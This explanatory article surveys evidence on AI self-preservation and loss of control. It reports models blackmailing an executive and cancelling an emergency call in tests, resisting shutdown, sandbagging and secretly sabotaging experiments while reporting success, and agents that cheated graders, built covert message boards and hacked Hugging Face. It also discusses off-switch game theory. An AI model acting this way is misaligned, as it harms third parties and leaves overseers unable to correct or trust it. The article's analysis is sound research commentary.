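| DeepSeek-R1 | 79 | 66 | 73 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 65 | 1 | 4 |
| GPT-4o | 15 | 0 | 6 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0 | 0 | 44 |

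GPT-4.1's misbehaviour depended most clearly on its goal. It often blackmailed Johnson when it had a goal to protect, but never when it faced only replacement. Opus 4 blackmailed him in 86% of runs even when it had no goal to protect. That looks more like self-preservation for its own sake, but Anthropic could not determine the cause. Some models reasoned that shutting them down must be a mistake because they had served the company well. Others questioned the claim that the new system had the same priorities.

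No model blackmailed anyone in control runs with neither a threat nor a clash of goals, so discovering a secret was not enough on its own to prompt blackmail. When the researchers told Opus 4 not to use personal affairs as leverage, its blackmail rate fell from 96% but was still 37%.

These figures are a poor guide to how often an agent would blackmail somebody in a real office, because the researchers had removed the agent's other options. The emails implied that colleagues had already failed to change Johnson's mind, that nobody available could overrule him, and that his likely successors agreed with him. The researchers also repeatedly reworded the scenario to make two of Anthropic's models more likely to misbehave. Anthropic knew of no such case outside a test, and found that models tended to use ethical methods when any were available.

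A model might also behave differently if it treats the situation as a test. In another 500 runs, the researchers asked Opus 4 to consider whether it was being tested before it acted. It blackmailed Johnson in 55% of the runs where it wrote that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of the runs where it wrote that it was in an evaluation. Tests may therefore understate the problem, though a model's written reasoning is unreliable evidence.

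In an even more artificial version, the executive was trapped in a server room with too little oxygen, and the model could cancel the call to the emergency services. Seven of the ten models for which Anthropic gave results cancelled it in more than half of the runs. After this, it is hard to argue that there are things models would never do in a story. It is much less certain how they would treat a real person in danger.

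### Models that avoided shutdown

In a second, much simpler experiment, Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous behaviour in AI systems, asked 13 models to solve a series of maths problems. Partway through, the models received a message saying that requesting the next problem would run a script that shut them down. The researchers counted a model as resisting shutdown if it still managed to answer further problems. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) reports that the three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted in 88% to 95% of runs.

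The models had an obvious reason to resist shutdown, since the researchers had told them to finish the problems. More surprisingly, some still resisted after the researchers told them to allow the shutdown. The rate of resistance fell to zero for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 2% when the researchers told it that shutdown took priority over "literally any other instruction".

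Rajamanoharan and Nanda of Google DeepMind suspected that the models could not tell which instruction took priority. For *Self preservation or instruction ambiguity* (2025), their team built a similar test for Gemini 2.5 Pro and counted anything except immediate compliance as a failure. With the original instructions, Gemini complied at once in only 7% of 1,000 runs. This rose to 84% when the researchers told it in advance that it must allow the shutdown. When they told it that the shutdown mattered more than the maths, and that the way to comply was to keep requesting problems, Gemini complied every time.

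The model still complied with the shutdown order when the researchers also told it that a newer model would replace it and that nothing of it would remain on the machine. The same instructions worked on o3 and o4-mini, both OpenAI models. All three models also complied every time when told to shut down after submitting their answers, though a model with a strong drive to survive should have resisted then too.

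Gemini's written reasoning often treated the shutdown warning as part of the puzzle. One of the researchers compared this to an escape room in which a voice announces that taking the key will end the game early. A player might well assume the real challenge is to get the key without ending the game.

Palisade's explanation was similar. *Incomplete tasks induce shutdown resistance in some frontier LLMs*, as its paper is titled, attributes the behaviour to unfinished work. (LLMs are large language models.) This is not entirely reassuring. A reader commenting on the DeepMind article pointed out that resisting shutdown to finish a task is just what instrumental convergence predicts. The reader argued that developers can forbid this one behaviour but can't list every other harmful shortcut in advance.

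One of the researchers replied that an AI is much less frightening if it takes its goals from its instructions than if it has lasting goals of its own. Its developers could give it an overriding instruction never to do anything they would object to if they knew all about it. This would help a great deal as long as models obeyed. But the DeepMind team also tried Palisade's clearer instructions and found that they worked less well than the team's own, so small changes in wording evidently matter a lot.

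Thorstad thinks we can learn little about catastrophes from the experiment. A model that avoids shutdown to finish some maths problems does no significant harm, and it might behave differently if continuing would be disastrous. He also notes that this was one study of one task, and that most of the resistance to shutdown that remained under clearer instructions came from Grok 4.

### The comparison with talking apes

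*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025), a paper from the UK government's AI Security Institute, compares this kind of research to attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes human language. When a chimpanzee called Washoe first saw a swan, she signed "water bird", and researchers thought they were close to a breakthrough. Later the psychologist Herbert Terrace systematically reviewed recordings of his own chimpanzee, Nim, and found that Nim's trainers had been prompting him without realising it.

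Summerfield and colleagues think that research on AI scheming, in which an AI covertly pursues goals that people do not want, has similar faults. They say it relies too much on anecdotes, uses too few control conditions, lacks clear theories and exaggerates its findings. One of their examples is a famous story in which GPT-4 supposedly hired a person online to get it past a test designed to keep out bots, and lied that it was blind. A researcher had suggested the hiring site and done the browsing.

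They also think the shutdown test sounds more sinister than it is, because the model is wavering between two conflicting orders. A model told to recommend one dessert and also told that another was better might waver in the same way, and nobody would consider that a threat to humanity. They object that the scenario in the blackmail study pushed models towards the unethical choice, and so reveals little about how often they would make it elsewhere. They compare a model to an actor who can play a gangster convincingly without being inclined to hurt anyone off stage.

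The criticism of the scenario is fair, but the blackmail study did have control runs, and no model blackmailed anybody in them. The threat and the clash of goals must therefore have caused the behaviour, even if both were artificial. As Shanahan pointed out, an agent that is only playing a part can still do real damage. Summerfield and colleagues say they want better experiments because they take the danger seriously.

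### Tests with better controls

In *SurvAIval*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) ran 15 models through 142 scenarios in which a simulated person leaves an agent to make a decision about itself, such as whether to shut down, hand its work to a replacement or report its own mistake. In 26.4% of nearly 7,000 runs, the agent argued against, delayed or prevented the step the person needed. The rate ranged from 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon to 64% for its older Gemini 3.1 Pro. Anthropic's small Claude Haiku 5.5 reached 61%, while its larger Opus 5.5 had one of the lowest rates. If ability alone produced a drive to survive, the newer Gemini and the larger Claude should have had the higher rates.

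Some of this behaviour is harmless. Zhang and colleagues' count includes agents that protested and then complied, and agents that handed the decision back to the person, which Haiku 5.5 did in 43% of its cases. They accept that this can be reasonable. But in 70% of all the cases they counted, the agent never took the step the person needed. In about a third, the agent promised to take it but didn't, so anybody who read only the conversation would have thought it had complied.

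Comparing similar scenarios is more informative than looking at the overall rate. When a high score on a knowledge test would get an agent replaced and deleted, agents deliberately gave wrong answers in 24% of runs, compared with 5% when it would not. Agents labelling data for a lie detector mislabelled it in 21% of runs when the detector would monitor them, compared with 7% when it would monitor another agent or a human employee. Both results suggest that agents sometimes act against a change because it affects them.

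A coding agent that had to uninstall itself and delete its memory resisted in only 10% of runs. This rose to 54% when the memory also held the only copy of a free clinic's notes, so most of the resistance in that case seems to have had more to do with the clinic than with the agent. When Zhang and colleagues changed the threat from permanent deletion to a restriction, agents blocked the step in 12% of runs instead of 24%. They cited their own fate much less often but mentioned the task as often as before. The agents' resistance therefore seems to have had several causes, and a remedy for one may not address the others.

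*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) followed up the blackmail study by looking for new kinds of misbehaviour. It notes that Anthropic has reported substantial progress on the original blackmail tests. In one scenario, Gemini 3.1 Pro runs experiments for an invented Google DeepMind project. The next experiment will remove features linked to introspection from a model. Gemini has objected, but the project leader has overruled it.

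In one run, Gemini secretly replaced the data the experiment needed with zeros, let the experiment go ahead and reported that it had succeeded. It admitted this only when the project leader asked detailed questions. Gemini secretly sabotaged the work in 11 of 20 runs. Kimi K2.6, a Chinese model, interfered secretly once, and the ten other models never did in a total of 200 runs. Several models interfered openly, including Claude Opus 4.6 in 13 of its 20 runs.

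Lynch and colleagues warn against ranking models by these figures, because they adjusted the scenario to bring out misbehaviour in particular models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro. Gemini wrote in 12 of its 20 runs that it might be in an evaluation. There is good evidence that some models will secretly work against the people in charge, but it comes from invented situations.

### The attack on Hugging Face

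The attack on Hugging Face was real, although it began with a test. The most detailed independent account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, sent Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra to OpenAI, along with Ryan Greenblatt of the research group Redwood Research.

On 7 July OpenAI began running tens of thousands of agents on a test of hacking ability. Each agent had to break into a piece of software through a specific weakness and bring back a secret code as proof. The agents were not supposed to be able to communicate with one another. About 95% of those that joined the attack were copies of an unreleased research model, which OpenAI called "highly persistent". The rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly available model.

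The test's designers estimate that they unintentionally made 30% to 40% of its tasks impossible. Agents with impossible tasks began looking for ways to cheat. Some found they could leave messages for others in an internal OpenAI service that all the agents used. Within a few hours of the first message on the main board, more than 50 agents were posting there. Eventually about 1,200 took part and exchanged over 70,000 messages and files.

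Greenblatt (2026) writes that within four hours the agents had a general way to cheat. They could produce the secret codes without breaking into anything, and OpenAI's grading program would have accepted them. But the agents acted on the false assumption that the program would also check how they had obtained the codes, so they spent days looking for ways to deceive it. One agent sent out hundreds of assignments, and the agents that received them often passed parts of the work on to others.

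The attack on Hugging Face grew out of this effort. The company's platform held other people's records of similar tests, and many agents wrote that they might learn there how the grading worked. On 10 July one agent found working credentials left exposed on the internet. Early the next morning it found a weakness in Hugging Face's systems, and within hours hundreds of agents had dropped other projects to join in. They got into private database records and private code repositories.

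About 700 agents took part in the attack, including over 90% of the 533 that were already active on the message board. METR used AI to sort the written reasoning of 100 agents that joined at the busiest time, and found that 97 mentioned information about the grading program or access to it, and 89 mentioned solutions or records of earlier attempts. Sixty-six showed a broader interest in credentials and shared computing infrastructure, and 21 expressed a wish to help other agents. Early on 12 July, most of the agents stopped running, and METR doesn't know why. Hugging Face locked out the rest the next day.

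### The limits of the investigation

The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. OpenAI first gave them only about 285 transcripts, which it had selected, and then a much fuller set after they pointed out what was missing. OpenAI set the dates they could examine and agreed with them on seven questions. It could also remove any non-public information, though METR states that it removed nothing important to the conclusions except where the report notes it.

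METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000. It also admits that it knew it might discourage companies from letting in outside investigators, and that this affected some drafting and redaction decisions, but it stands by its conclusions.

There were also about 1,300 transcripts, most of them far too long to read in the time available, so the investigators gave much of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. These agents made errors and often adopted the point of view of the agents whose transcripts they were reading. The investigators saw no sign that the reading agents had lied to them, but they could not rule it out.

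METR's report is much better evidence of what the agents did than of why they did it, because METR could not run the research model and did not examine how training had produced the behaviour. It also did not examine how well OpenAI's safeguards worked or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

### Earlier warnings and other cases

OpenAI's agents had used unauthorised message boards during training since May. On 26 June an agent gained full control of the internal service that other agents later used for the main board. On 4 July heavy traffic from agents caused an outage of the service, and OpenAI began a security investigation. It dealt with the weakness behind the June break-in and replaced the service with a fresh copy, which erased all the messages. OpenAI allowed tests to restart on 7 July, and by the next day agents were leaving messages for one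 another again.

By mid-October 2026 OpenAI had disclosed 19 cases of misbehaviour by its agents. Most dated from May or June, according to Fortune, so the attack on Hugging Face came relatively late in the series. OpenAI may have discovered some of the earlier cases only after the attack, but it knew about the outage before it restarted the tests.

OpenAI found and published nineteen cases, but that count doesn't show how often its agents misbehave. Even in July, the 1,200 agents on the main board were a small fraction of the tens of thousands in the test. But most of those that had been on the board for some hours joined the attack when they had the chance. METR also mentions reports that other companies' agents set up similar message boards, so the problem isn't confined to OpenAI.

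### Whether the agents did what people had asked

Amodei took the incident as a warning about what a more capable group of agents could do. LeCun blamed leaky sandboxes, and Jordan blamed bad engineering.

METR's account supports LeCun and Jordan in several ways. OpenAI gave the agents a shared service that did not keep them apart, and restarted the tests only three days after the outage. It had also turned off filters that would probably have blocked many of GPT-5.6 Sol's actions, in order to measure hacking ability. The agents could not have reached Hugging Face from a secure sandbox.

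That explains how the agents got out, but not why they attacked another company. LeCun says they were doing exactly what people had asked, but the instructions METR saw contradict this. Under those instructions, each agent was allowed to use only the intended weakness and would fail if it did anything else. Agents discussed this rule at length and went to great trouble to get around it.

Many agents also wrote that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task. One wrote that the user "only authorizes target server, not HF infra". Another wrote, "external infrastructure exploit is outside intended scope. However task impossible, peers doing it", and decided to continue. METR found no agent that concluded the attack was part of its assignment, though it checked for this in only 10 to 30 transcripts.

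Ethical objections changed what some agents did. One agent refused to take part because the activity was malicious. Another kept using stolen credentials but did not delete or restart any of Hugging Face's machines. When an agent suggested using a hacked system to email the owner of a private dataset, another objected that this would be manipulation, and the first agent dropped the idea. But these were exceptions. METR found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none of them did.

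These notes may not reveal why the agents acted, but they show that the agents needed no hidden information to work out where the limits were. Google DeepMind uses "mistake" for cases in which the system lacks the information to foresee the harm, so the attack was not a mistake in that sense.

LeCun could reply that training a system to do something is a way of asking for it. OpenAI trained its agents to pass tests, work together and not give up, and they did. That training probably explains much of their behavior, but it doesn't show that the agents were under control. A system that learns in training to keep going when it is told to stop is misaligned in the ordinary sense of the word.

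Bad engineering and misaligned agents may therefore both have contributed. It is harder to say how far better engineering would help. The agents were communicating again soon after OpenAI had replaced the shared service, and by 13 July they had regained full control of it. LeCun could fairly say that OpenAI should have separated the agents properly from the start. But an engineer containing such agents can't assume that closing one gap will stop them from looking for others.

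### What the agents were after

The main aim of the agents in METR's report was to get a pass mark in a test. They gathered credentials, computing power and help from other agents because these were useful for cheating, which fits the idea of an instrumental goal well. The report gives no sign that they planned to rule over people. The incident is good evidence that agents can seek resources without being told to, but much weaker evidence that they would seek lasting power over people.

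The agents also did not put their own survival first. Several of those that sacrificed themselves for the group had written that they had probably already lost their chance of a pass, so staying in operation was no longer much use to them.

The agents also made little effort to hide from people. They often looked for ways past automatic security checks, but METR found only a few weak examples of attempts to avoid human notice, such as an innocent-sounding description attached to harmful code. About 7% of the transcripts contained commands or results that agents had falsified, but those METR found were obvious, small-scale attempts to fool the grading program.

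The agents also sometimes worked together poorly. One announced a risky step, gave the others about 40 seconds to object, and went ahead when none did. Others overwrote one another's work or made confident predictions that were wrong.

This may not have been loss of control in the strict sense, because people could still stop at least part of it. When Hugging Face cut off access, some of the remaining agents noted that their credentials had stopped working, and then waited. That part of the incident looks more like a deviation than bounded loss of control on Apollo Research's scale. But the agents' intrusion into OpenAI's own systems continued after 13 July, and METR did not examine how hard it was to stop.

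## Whether AI could overpower people, and whether people could switch it off

Agents that wait when locked out, as some of OpenAI's did, could not take over, whatever their goals. For AI to rule over people, it would have to become capable enough to overpower them, and people would have to fail to stop it in time. Many people who dismiss the fear reject one or both of these premises, so they have little need to settle what goals a machine would have.

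### Doubts about how capable AI will become

At a press event in Seoul in October, LeCun said that an AI takeover was science fiction and that today's AI was not clever enough to control humanity. *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박* (박, 2026) reports his view that current systems, except in mathematics and software development, do little more than reproduce what people already know. He also thinks they understand too little of the physical world, and that only a new kind of AI could cope with situations outside its training. He expects gradual progress in many fields, so that no AI with superhuman powers could suddenly appear and take charge.

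LeCun's two exceptions, mathematics and programming, are important because AI research relies heavily on both, and programming skill is also useful for attacking software. A system that was brilliant at these and poor at everything else could not govern a country, but it might break into the computers a country depends on, or help to build a successor with fewer weaknesses.

Gradual progress would help, because weak systems would misbehave before strong ones existed, and people could learn from the failures. But AI could still overpower people eventually if they didn't use that time to prevent it.

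Jordan doubts that superintelligence is coming at all. As he described Hinton's argument to Cerf, scientists have worked out how the brain works, so engineers can reproduce it in silicon, make as many copies as they like and combine what the copies learn, producing a kind of exponential growth. Jordan believes none of this. But the argument could hold without the claim about the brain, since a machine doesn't have to work like a brain to be dangerous. Making copies is already routine, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face were copies of just two models and shared what they found. It is much less certain that pooling knowledge would lead to exponential growth, because the copies may all repeat the same bad idea.

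### Whether intelligence brings power

Milton Mueller, who studies technology policy at Georgia Tech, thinks the fear confuses computing power with autonomy, according to TUN's *Georgia Tech Scholar*. A chatbot needs a user's prompt, and a recommendation system needs somebody to tell it what to maximise, so faster computers will not make either start acting on its own. When AI seems to go wrong, Mueller argues, the fault usually lies in the goals people gave it. One program that controlled a boat in a video game scored more points by circling part of the course than it could by racing. Companies exploit loopholes in regulations in much the same way, and computer scientists can reprogram a machine that does so.

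Autonomy may not arise by itself, but companies are deliberately building it into agents. The boat is also a favourite example among people who worry about AI, because it pursued what its designers rewarded rather than what they wanted. The designers could correct it because a boat in a game could not stop them.

Mueller also argues that to take over the world, an AI system would need robots, factories, energy and communication networks, and some way to maintain them. A program in a data centre has none of these, but it might get them through people, as human rulers do. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) describes how a superintelligence could make money on financial markets, impersonate people and spread persuasive messages. Still, an AI that worked through people would be limited by its need for their cooperation until robots could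 replace them.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor question whether intelligence is the right thing to worry about. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society but remained tools. In a passage that Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes, they separate intelligence into capability and power, and define power as the ability to change one's environment. Because people get most of their power from tools, and AI is another tool, they see no useful sense in which AI is more intelligent than people who use it. They expect people and organisations to keep most of the control, and more and more jobs to consist of controlling AI.

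This is a good answer to anyone who assumes that the cleverest party always wins. But comparing AI with people who have AI works only if the people's AI is on their side. If a bank relied on AI agents to keep out intruders, and those agents were as unreliable as OpenAI's, the bank would be weaker than it looked. How much power AI gives people therefore depends partly on how well developers can align it.

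Narayanan and Kapoor also expect the largest effects of AI to take decades, because people must turn each new method into useful products and then learn to work with them. They say they don't know what would follow the world they describe, and they see no need to guess because they reject the idea of a sudden jump in AI's abilities.

More recently, they have taken rapid progress more seriously. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI to keep improving quickly but think the speed of its effects will depend on how fast people and organisations change. AI might speed up the discovery of new drugs, for example, but clinical trials would still take years. They criticise both AI enthusiasts and some of AI's fiercest opponents for assuming that a superintelligence would remove such obstacles.

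Obstacles of this kind slow down anyone who needs permission, such as a hospital waiting for regulators to approve a drug, but they don't stop a hacker from breaking into the hospital's computers. Slow institutions may even make such attacks easier, because schools, hospitals and water companies can take years to fix weaknesses in their software. But factories and power plants take time to build no matter who wants them, and an institution that has been slow to adopt AI has less to lose if the AI goes wrong.

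### AI that helps to build AI

Much of the worry about sudden progress comes from recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that produces better AI, which then does that research better. The mathematician I. J. Good described such an intelligence explosion in 1965. Amodei thinks it has begun, and dates a drastic acceleration in AI progress to about the summer of 2026.

Kapoor and colleagues want to test such claims. Most tests of whether AI can do AI research use tasks where success is easy to check, such as making code run faster, and models have improved rapidly at these. The researchers also gave agents open-ended research projects and sent the resulting papers to experts, who rejected them without hesitation. Kapoor and colleagues see a "growing chasm" between the two kinds of task.

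A plausible reason for this is that developers can train a model on millions of attempts at a task if a program can score the results, but no program can reliably score the value of a research question. If AI did four-fifths of the work in no time and people did the rest at their usual speed, research would go five times as fast. That is far from an explosion, but it would still leave safety researchers with a fifth of the time. Kapoor and colleagues expect to repeat their tests with better models, which may soon succeed where models failed in 2026.

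### The forecast about the internet

In September Amodei worried that within six to 12 months a group of agents might be able to seize "the entire internet" with a lasting botnet, and that the damage could run to hundreds of billions of dollars. A botnet is a network of hijacked computers that an attacker controls remotely, usually without their owners' knowledge.

Amodei said that such agents might be able to do this, but not that they would. His forecast assumes that AI keeps improving at its recent pace and that the new agents are more capable than OpenAI's but about as badly aligned. Their attacks would also have to improve faster than everyone else's defenses, and defenders can use AI too.

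Security specialists interviewed for *Anthropic's CEO thinks AI agents could hack the internet* (Sabin, 2026) disagreed about the forecast. Numa Dhamani of the security company iVerify thought that taking over the whole internet would be expensive and nearly impossible because it has so many different networks and technologies. Greg Notch of Expel, another security company, called the idea far-fetched and complained that anyone can invent science fiction plots if they don't have to show how those plots could become reality.

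Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, which trains security staff, described the cost of running AI agents as "a clear leash we've never had on a botnet". An ordinary botnet runs on its victims' devices and needs little else. A hijacked laptop could carry out an AI agent's commands but could not run the very large model that writes them, so somebody has to supply that model and the computing power. A company that sells access to a model can watch for attacks and cut them off. An attacker who uses an open-weight model avoids this monitoring but still has to pay for computing.

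But attackers may not need to take over the whole internet to do serious damage. Rahul Madduluri of Doppel, another security company, told Sabin that groups of agents could already do many billions of dollars in damage by getting into a few widely used software providers. Ortutay (2026) notes in *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios* that a single faulty update from a cybersecurity company grounded flights and disrupted hospitals and banks around the world in 2024. Franzen (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO says AI swarm could ‘take over the entire Internet’* that in May 2026 OpenAI's agents targeted another shared supplier, RubyGems, a site where programmers download ready-made code, and that researchers linked the agents to hundreds of malicious packages there.

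"The entire internet" is probably an exaggeration, but the damage Amodei describes does not depend on it. That damage would not amount to an AI takeover. Hundreds of billions of dollars is less than 1% of what the world economy produces in a year, and people could presumably rebuild their networks, though at great cost. On Apollo Research's scale, this would be bounded loss of control. It could become worse if people could not get rid of the agents, or if the agents also disabled power grids and water supplies.

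The period Amodei named does not begin until March 2027, so it is too early to say he was wrong. Developments since September mostly concern the safeguards. Altman agreed within hours that companies should slow down and, like Amodei, promised to give outside evaluators the same access as employees. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) reports that Anthropic has begun working with such evaluators and that a White House accord recommends similar steps for the whole industry. He now also wants a legal speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement.

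This gives people a better chance of noticing if the next agents don't behave better, though it doesn't show that they will. It also makes the forecast harder to judge, because if the internet is still working normally in September 2027, Amodei may have been wrong about what agents could do, or companies may have taken his advice.

### Chances to intervene

Turing suggested in a BBC talk in 1951 that people might keep machines in a subservient position by "turning off the power at strategic moments". Eric Schmidt, then chairman of Google's parent company, made the same point in 2016, when he asked whether people wouldn't notice and turn off the computers if an AI tried to wipe them out. Pinker advised against building a malevolent, all-powerful and tamperproof computer.

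Swoboda and colleagues turn remarks like these into a single argument, which they then criticise. Before a superintelligence could destroy humanity, people would have to pass several checkpoints:

- They would have to build it.
- They would have to give up control of the resources it needs to keep running.
- They would have to automate the entire economy.
- They would have to give it access to weapons of mass destruction.
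- They would have to leave it running after it became a threat.

People could step in at any of these five points, so a catastrophe could happen only if they missed every opportunity. If they had an even chance of stepping in at each point, and the chances were independent, they would miss all five about 3% of the time. But the chances are unlikely to be independent. A company that ignored one warning because a rival was close behind would probably ignore the next for the same reason, and a system that had fooled its developers once might fool them again.

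Swoboda and colleagues think the best opportunity to stop a superintelligence is before anybody builds it. People would have to recognise that they were about to build something dangerous and then agree not to. They may fail to recognise the danger, because new models have sometimes had abilities that nobody predicted, and the tools for looking inside a model can produce plausible but wrong explanations. Agreement is also difficult. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the risks of new technologies, published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in developing the most powerful systems, but no leading company paused.

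The leading companies' attitudes have since changed somewhat. Amodei and Altman now want to slow down, but in his November essay Amodei still calls a halt infeasible and undesirable, partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. Competition has therefore not removed this checkpoint, but it gives each company and country a reason to rush through it.

Swoboda and colleagues doubt that the later checkpoints would hold, because they think a superintelligence could get money and weapons by hacking and would anticipate any attempt to shut it down. This follows almost directly from their definition of a superintelligence as something that greatly exceeds people at almost everything, including planning and persuasion. But real systems may for years be excellent at some things and poor at others, and OpenAI's agents made many clumsy mistakes. The later checkpoints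 are much more useful against a system like that.

Another argument for these checkpoints, made by Blake Richards and three other researchers in 2023, is that a superintelligence would look after people because it would need them to supply it with electricity and chips. They compared an AI's dependence on people to people's dependence on plants for oxygen. This is some reason to doubt that AI would exterminate people while it still needed them, but not to doubt that it would rule over them, since rulers have always needed the people they ruled.

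People may also depend on an AI system too much to switch it off easily. *Why Loss of Control Is Not Science Fiction*, from the advocacy group Center for Humane Technology, describes a hypothetical company that wants to retire an AI system on which hospitals, banks and infrastructure rely. Anyone who wanted to keep it running, including the system itself, would have plenty of ways to push back. Even if the system did not resist, its owners might leave it on, at least until they had a replacement, if switching it off meant that hospitals lost their records and payments stopped. The group thinks that people are far more likely to hand over decisions to AI gradually than to face a sudden rebellion.

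Finally, people might have to switch off an AI system in more than one place. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, told Ortutay that a system could contact a company that rents out computing power and find a way to run there instead of on its developer's machines. It might pay for the service itself, or run there without the paying customers knowing. It could then spread by hacking more hardware or getting money such as Bitcoin.

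John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, replied that this was "completely unrealistic", because the cleverest models need massive data centres to run and few places in the world could host them. That makes a runaway copy much easier to find. Weaker models are less constrained because they need less equipment, and Kapoor and colleagues expect highly capable models to remain widely available. Thickstun's answer therefore holds for the strongest systems of 2026, but it depends on the price of computing power and on how much a small model can do, and both are changing in the attackers' favour.

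### The off-switch game

A machine would be safer if it had no reason to interfere with its off switch. Russell's coffee robot has such a reason. In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, including Russell, looked for a kind of machine that doesn't.

The game has two players, a human and a robot. The robot's only aim is to do what is best for the human, but it isn't sure what that is. The robot moves first. It can act without asking, which includes disabling its off switch, it can switch itself off, or it can tell the human what it plans to do and wait for the human to either let it go ahead or switch it off.

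Suppose a gardening robot is deciding whether to cut down an old tree. Cutting it down would be worth 10 to the owner if she would be glad of the extra light, or −20 if she would be heartbroken because her father planted it. She knows how she would feel, but the robot can only estimate a 60% chance that she would be glad.

If the robot cuts down the tree without asking, the average result is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−20) = −2. If it switches itself off, the result is 0. If it asks, she lets it go ahead when she would be glad and switches it off when she would not, so the average is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6. The robot therefore gets the best average result by asking and leaving its off switch alone.

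Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that this holds for any plan, as long as the human never makes a mistake. If the plan is worth *U* to the human, a robot that asks first gets *U* when *U* is positive and 0 when it is negative, because the human stops every harmful plan. On average, asking is never worse than always acting or never acting, and it is better whenever the robot is uncertain whether *U* is positive or negative. The off switch is useful to the robot because the human's decision gives it information about *U*. If the robot were switched off at random, it would do at least as well by deciding for itself.

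People do make mistakes, however, and *The Off-Switch Game* models them as making mistakes mostly when little is at stake. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) gives a formula that also covers a human who is equally likely to make a mistake whatever is at stake.

Suppose the robot is now 90% sure the owner would be glad to lose the tree, but she gives the wrong answer 30% of the time. Cutting the tree down without asking is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 20 = 7. If the robot asks, it gets the 10 only when she would be glad and says so, and it gets the −20 when she would be heartbroken but mistakenly lets it go ahead. Asking is therefore worth 0.9 × 0.7 × 10 − 0.1 × 0.3 × 20 = 5.7, so the robot does better not to ask.

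| How sure the robot is that the plan is good | How often the human errs | Act without asking | Switch itself off | Ask the human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | never | −2 | 0 | 6 |
| 60% | 30% of the time | −2 | 0 | 1.8 |
| 90% | never | 7 | 0 | 9 |
| 90% | 30% of the time | 7 | 0 | 5.7 |

The surer the robot is, the fewer mistakes it will tolerate from its owner. With the same payoffs, a robot that is 60% sure will keep asking as long as the owner errs less than about 43% of the time. At 90% the limit is about 18%, and at 99% it is 2%. A completely certain robot would defer only to somebody who never made a mistake. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025), which treats the human's decision as a signal to the machine, also concludes that a machine will defer to a fallible human only if it is uncertain.

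A robot should sometimes overrule a human. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not let the child switch it off. But overruling people becomes a problem when the robot is more confident than it should be. Suppose cutting down a tree is worth 10 if the owner would be glad and −20 if not. A robot that thinks there is a 90% chance the owner would be glad will expect an average result of 7 and cut the tree down. If the real chance is 60%, the average result will be −2. Letting the owner decide would have raised it to 1.8, even if the owner was wrong 30% of the time.

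Designers can't solve this by making every robot extremely unsure of itself. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence it had. Making it less sure than that made it more willing to defer but less useful to the human, and this loss grew with the number of actions it could choose from. So a company may have to give up some performance to get a machine that accepts correction, and a competitor may decide not to make that trade.

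### What the game leaves out

The most important assumption is that the robot's only goal is the good of the human. Developers don't yet know how to ensure this, and people who fear AI doubt that it will be true. A machine that was certain its goal was to make paperclips would learn nothing from a human reaching for the off switch. *The Veto Variable* likewise says that the result no longer holds once an agent treats its goal as settled and sees human intervention only as interference. The game is therefore more useful as a design for a safe machine than as a prediction about the machines that companies are building. Developers train today's language models to earn high scores, which doesn't guarantee that the models have the kind of uncertainty the game assumes.

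Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also point out that the robot in their game can learn what the human wants only by asking. If it had other ways to find out, it might disable the switch, gather the information and then decide for itself. The gardening robot could read the owner's letters, for instance. The game also consists of a single decision, whereas a real system makes thousands. It might defer on the small ones while secretly arranging to avoid deferring on a large one.

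The owner in the example also knows everything that matters about the tree. But suppose the robot has found a disease in the roots and expects the tree to fall on the house, and has no way to convince her. She would refuse if it asked, so it might do better to act without asking, even though she is perfectly rational. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) proves that a machine can have reason to disable its switch in cases like this, where each side sees only part of the situation. It also shows that differences in knowledge can affect the machine's willingness to defer in unexpected ways, and that giving the human more information does not always help. The original result becomes less reliable as an AI knows more things that people don't.

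The game also has only one robot, one human and a switch that works unless the robot interferes with it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues left out deception, physical force and groups of humans or machines to keep the model simple. These same things make the checkpoints unreliable. If a robot lies about its plan, the human is judging a different plan, and a robot with a copy elsewhere can let its owner switch it off and lose nothing.

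Other researchers have tried to make machines accept shutdown without relying on uncertainty, and Wängberg and colleagues list several proposals. Designers could make a machine value staying on and being switched off equally. They could prevent it from ever learning about the switch. Or they could make it prefer to be off, so that it would shut itself down as soon as it could do damage. Each proposal has a drawback. For example, a machine that prefers to be off is not much use, and one that doesn't know about its switch might break it by accident.

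According to *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025), a good solution must ensure that the machine shuts down when somebody presses the button, doesn't try to cause or prevent the pressing, and otherwise does its job well. It is easy to meet either the two button requirements or the job requirement, but many researchers have found it hard to meet all three at once.

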